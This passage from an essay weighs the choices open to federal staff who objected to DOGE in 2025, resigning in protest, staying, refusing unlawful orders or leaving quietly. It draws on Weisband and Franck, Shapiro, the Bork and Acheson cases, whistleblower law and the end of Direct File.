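In their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975), written after Vietnam and Watergate, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck argued for public resignation. Robert Shapiro's law journal review, *Book Review* (1976), described their proposal as an internal check on the presidency. Officials who opposed a policy would resign and say why, giving the public inside information and starting a debate. Weisband and Franck thought this did the country good even when the protester was wrong about the policy. The signatories had a further reason to resign. D.K. told NPR that an expert who stays lends DOGE credibility.

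Weisband and Franck found that American officials who protested paid heavily for it, while British ministers did not.

| Officials who resigned in the 20th century, up to the mid-1970s | In protest | Quietly |
|---|---|---|
| US: regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| US: returned to government at all | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Britain: regained an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Only 8.7% of the Americans who resigned went public, compared with 53.8% of the British. Weisband and Franck thought British ministers were freer to protest because they kept their seats in Parliament.

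These percentages are for senior officials who hoped for another senior post. Engineers at the US Digital Service (USDS) had less to lose, since most had taken a pay cut to join and could go back to the technology industry. But D.K. feared retaliation, and most of the 21 have never given their names. Weisband and Franck's definition requires public criticism to be "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable." Naveen Eluthesen, who criticized DOGE under his own name, clearly meets this requirement, while the anonymous signatories meet it only as a group.

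Shapiro objected that acting on conscience does not make a resignation admirable, because a protester can also be vain or mistaken. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for leaving President Truman's cabinet on moral grounds, but Truman said Ickes left because he "wanted to be President in the worst way." Shapiro thought praise for a protest should depend on the issue, the person's judgment and the results. By that standard, the 21 deserve praise only if their charges against DOGE are sound, and the evidence is better for some charges than for others.

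Their protest was also one of many. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* counts 72 officials who resigned publicly in the early months of Trump's second term, so the signatories are more than a quarter of the total. CREW calls this level of protest "without known precedent." But Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counted more than 100 principled resignations during Trump's first term, so resigning in protest was not new in 2025, though the pace may have been.

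### Staying to protect the work

People who depend on a government website still need it to work after its engineers resign. One former USDS employee told Washingtonian (*I'm Angry at Elon Musk*, 2025) that delighted colleagues at other agencies said "You're still here!" whenever the employee turned up to a meeting.

Shapiro's more famous example is from October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, left rather than obey. Robert Bork, the next in line, also opposed the order, but he carried it out and stayed because he thought the department would otherwise be "crippled." He then kept the prosecution team running and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead it. Shapiro thought Bork's choice took at least as much courage as resigning. But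 to stay, Bork had to carry out an order he opposed, a position the signatories wanted to avoid.

Merici Vinton stayed at USDS longer than the 21. She had joined in 2021 and was one of the architects of Direct File, the free tax-filing website. CNN's *'It is a wrecking ball'*, based on an interview with her, places her departure weeks after DOGE's takeover but gives no date. She was probably still there after 25 February. In The Jackpot's *'It Is a Wrecking Ball'*, which reproduces part of the interview, she recalls that staff got no formal announcement of Amy Gleason's appointment even after the press had reported it.

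Vinton had some reason to think her project would survive. Direct File was cheap and popular, and DOGE said it wanted efficient government. "I took DOGE at their word," she recalled in FedScoop's *Direct File died under Trump*. According to Defector's *Free, Easy, Dead*, Steve Davis praised the program and Gleason told her it had the administration's support. Its developers were willing to rename it "TrumpFile."

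Sam Corcos, whom DOGE had sent to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also supported Direct File at first. Days after he met current and former members of an alliance of tax-software companies, he began to argue that it cost too much and was growing too slowly. He then told the team to expect no new investment. Defector doesn't blame him alone, because the industry had also increased its lobbying and 30 House Republicans had urged Trump to end the program.

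Two days after the 2025 filing season closed, the Associated Press reported that the administration planned to eliminate Direct File. The program had served taxpayers in 25 states that season, up from 12 the year before, and 94% of them rated it excellent or above average, according to FedScoop. The IRS later published most of the code. The people who kept working on Direct File could not save it, but they gave taxpayers one more season and left code that another administration could reuse.

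Vinton also learned things that the 21 had left too early to see. She had watched DOGE's staff at the IRS and described them to CNN as often young, new to government and free to decide their own activities. When she spoke publicly, she could describe what they were doing, while D.K. had mostly been able to describe what she feared.

Staying also carries a moral risk. Clark discusses the legal scholar David Luban's concepts of "desk perpetrators", officials who do harm through office work, and "desk mitigators", who use their positions to limit it. Luban warned sternly about the danger of remaining. An engineer who stays to limit harm may end up contributing to it through small compromises, and USDS engineers did not choose their own projects. The employee whom agency colleagues were so glad to see told Washingtonian that DOGE could have ordered a change of project on any day.

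### Refusing an unlawful order

An engineer can also stay and refuse only the orders that are wrong. The manager must then drop the order, find someone else to carry it out or punish the refusal, and any of these may leave a record. Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, did something similar in January 2017, when she told the Justice Department not to defend Trump's travel ban. Trump fired her. Davis (2017) pointed out in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* that her memo, unlike a statement made after leaving, came from someone still in office.

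Federal law bars an agency from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require the employee to "violate a law, rule, or regulation" (5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(9)(D)). Congress passed the original version in 1989, and it covered only orders to violate "a law." A U.S. House of Representatives report describes that version as a rejection of the older policy that federal employees should "obey first, grieve later." *Senate Report 115-30* traces the addition of rules and regulations to a federal court decision on the scope of the original wording. Congress approved the wider version unanimously in 2017, and Trump signed it.

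The provision covers some of what the signatories feared. Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* considers IRS or Social Security staff whose superior tells them to release legally protected information, and concludes that they need not obey. But employees cannot use the provision against a lawful policy they dislike, so it would not have let the 21 refuse harmless work because they believed their presence made DOGE look respectable.

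It is also unclear whether the provision covered them. It binds "agencies", and the definition it relies on includes departments, government corporations and independent establishments, but not obviously a White House office. In *Haddon v. Walters* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the staff who run the president's residence did not work for an executive agency in this sense. A technology unit that sends engineers into other departments has a better claim to be an agency. However, the US DOGE Service had left the Office of Management and Budget and was telling CREW that it was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. That law uses a different definition, so the argument would not have settled an employment case, but an engineer relying on the right to refuse should have expected a dispute over whether it applied.

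Even employees whom the law clearly covers may find it hard to use. An employee fired for refusing can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases, and the Merit Systems Protection Board can order the agency to reinstate them with back pay. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) warns that this can take months in normal times, and that many people cannot afford to wait. Some employees, and even some of their lawyers, don't know the right exists. By March 2025, Trump had also tried to remove the leaders of both bodies.

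USDS staff might not have known whose orders they were refusing. Vinton told CNN that Gleason said she was mainly overseeing the legacy work and was "not calling the shots elsewhere." Vinton never understood who, apart from the treasury secretary, directed DOGE's people at the IRS. An engineer who gets an informal request for access from someone whose position is unclear may struggle to prove later that it was an order.

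### Lawyers and software engineers

Government lawyers faced a similar choice that winter, but their orders were clearer and their professional rules stronger. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi warned Justice Department lawyers that they could face discipline or dismissal for refusing to sign a brief or appear in court. Later that month the department told prosecutors to drop the corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, refused and resigned, as did John Keller, the acting head of the department's public integrity section.

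A lawyer in Sassoon's position can cite professional rules as well as personal conscience. Federal law holds government lawyers to the ethics rules of the states where they work, and a state can take away the license of a lawyer who breaks them. A lawyer who signs a court filing also vouches for it to a judge. For the ABA Journal, Amanda Robert and two colleagues interviewed six lawyers who had left the government. Those with ethical objections mentioned their oath and unethical instructions but didn't name a particular rule. The rules still give such objections weight, because a manager who insists is asking the lawyer to risk a career.

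Most software engineers have nothing like this. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, tells computing professionals in its code of ethics to avoid harm, respect privacy and report risks in the systems they work on. It can expel a member who breaks the code, but an engineer does not need to be a member to get a job. The 21 could have cited the code to explain themselves, but they could not have told DOGE that they would lose their licenses if they obeyed. DOGE could also give the work to anyone with the skill and the access.

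Stronger rules did not make it much easier for lawyers to stay. According to Brookings, another Justice Department official signed the request to drop the Adams case to save colleagues from being fired. At the department's Civil Rights Division, nearly 250 lawyers, about 70% of its staff lawyers, had left or planned to leave by the end of May 2025. One of them, Cheyenne Chambers, told Robert that part of her wanted "to stay and fight" for the cases her superiors were dropping. She turned down the first deferred resignation offer but took the second, after she was reassigned to different work by email without her boss's knowledge.

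Some lawyers also left before they had to refuse anything. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, quotes a PBS report on a US attorney named Barker, whose staff were preparing to charge protesters in Spokane with conspiracy. He could not support the charge and worried whether he could act ethically if he stayed, so he resigned. D.K. reasoned in much the same way, but Barker was troubled by a specific case.

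### Leaving quietly

The democratic argument for the White House's position, that voters can remove a president but not an engineer, also counts against public protest and open refusal. On this view, career staff should give honest advice, carry out lawful decisions, and resign quietly if they cannot do so. Shapiro admired Dean Acheson for doing this in 1933, when he left Franklin Roosevelt's administration over economic policy. Acheson would not carry out the policy, but he did not think he had the right to cripple it with a sensational public debate, so he left Roosevelt to answer for it to Congress and the voters.

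Feaver (2017), in *Resign in Protest?*, made a stricter case about military officers. He argued that they can already advise their superiors through the chain of command, and that the country would rarely gain from their provoking a crisis to publicize their disagreement. His argument is strongest for people who command armed force. It also depends on having a superior to advise, and the 21 staff did not know who theirs was.

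Davis favored quiet departure for a more practical reason. He concluded from Weisband and Franck's evidence that American political culture punishes protest, so objectors should leave with a bland excuse and keep their disagreements private. This is sensible career advice, but it does not show that silence is right. Weisband and Franck instead wanted the public to respect dissenters so that protesting would do them less harm.

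Acheson's example also suits DOGE poorly. Congress and the newspapers could debate Roosevelt's economic policy without Acheson. In February 2025 outsiders knew little about what DOGE was doing inside government computer systems, and the White House would not name the service's administrator. Voters cannot hold a president responsible for conduct they never hear about. The 21 revealed few new facts about those systems, but they told the public that a large part of the technical staff no longer trusted the people in charge.

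Weisband and Franck also thought that secretly undermining a bad policy from inside could be a worthy alternative to protest. That is much harder to reconcile with elected government than resigning or openly refusing, because both of those leave the president free to find someone else.

### Whether resigning helped DOGE

An awkward objection for anyone who resigned to oppose DOGE is that the 21 resignations helped the administration shrink the government, as it wanted. They also saved the government money, because the 21 went without the months of pay that came with the deferred resignation offer.

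Resignations shrank the federal workforce far more than firings did. *Trauma, Not Dignity* (Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh, 2026) reports that about 360,000 people, roughly one in six, left the federal government in Trump's first year, while 106,000 were hired. Most of those who left resigned or retired, and the deferred resignation program was the largest source of departures. By August 2026, the net loss since January 2025 was about 280,000 people, or 12.1%.

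But Moynihan and colleagues argue that many of these resignations were not really voluntary. The government promised employees a dignified exit while warning them that most agencies would probably shrink, so people who turned down the offer risked losing their jobs later with nothing. The researchers also describe Sheri Mecklenburg, a federal prosecutor who left in 2026 after a dispute with her politically appointed boss over a case against protesters. "This is not a voluntary departure," she wrote in her public letter.

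Coercion only partly explains why the 21 resigned. The interviews and layoffs had put them under pressure too, but they agreed on a date and gave moral reasons for going. That pressure weakens the charge that they helped DOGE by leaving. If most of them would have been gone within a year, as later departures suggest, the government lost some months of their work rather than a lasting technical team.

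Those months could still have mattered to particular projects, and the government was losing skills that would be hard to replace. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of USDS, told Nextgov/FCW that without the service the government could not respond to sudden needs as it had with covidtests.gov, the site for ordering free COVID-19 tests. He predicted higher costs and more waste and fraud.

Jennifer Pahlka, who helped found USDS, was more sympathetic to DOGE's stated aims. In a mid-February interview, before the 21 resigned, she agreed that the government relied too much on contractors and needed its own technical staff. She also thought it should be easier to fire people who were wrong for their jobs. But she called DOGE's cuts "very indiscriminate" (Kwon, 2025, *She co-founded the office that became DOGE. Now, she sees 'irresponsible transformation.'*). If Pahlka and Dickerson are right, the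 resignations helped DOGE cut staff but made it harder to modernize the government's technology.

Pahlka's own hero, Yadira Sánchez, had stayed at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services for about 25 years. When colleagues resisted her, she came back and warned them that a bad decision would drive doctors out of Medicare. This is voice in Hirschman's sense, and it works only if someone in charge will listen. Moynihan and colleagues add that people with marketable skills are the most likely to accept an offer to leave, so a government that invites everyone to go may lose people like Sánchez first.

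By late 2026, writers were paying as much attention to the pressure on people who left as to their principles. Moynihan and colleagues cite an October New Yorker article by Eyal Press to show that Mecklenburg's case was not unusual. They mention a prosecutor who resigned after Trump appointees demanded that she apologize for pursuing the Adams case. Artie Moffa, who has collected 25 resignation letters in a book, said in Federal News Network's *New project uses resignation letters* (2026) that the letter writers describe what Musk's cuts were like for the people affected.
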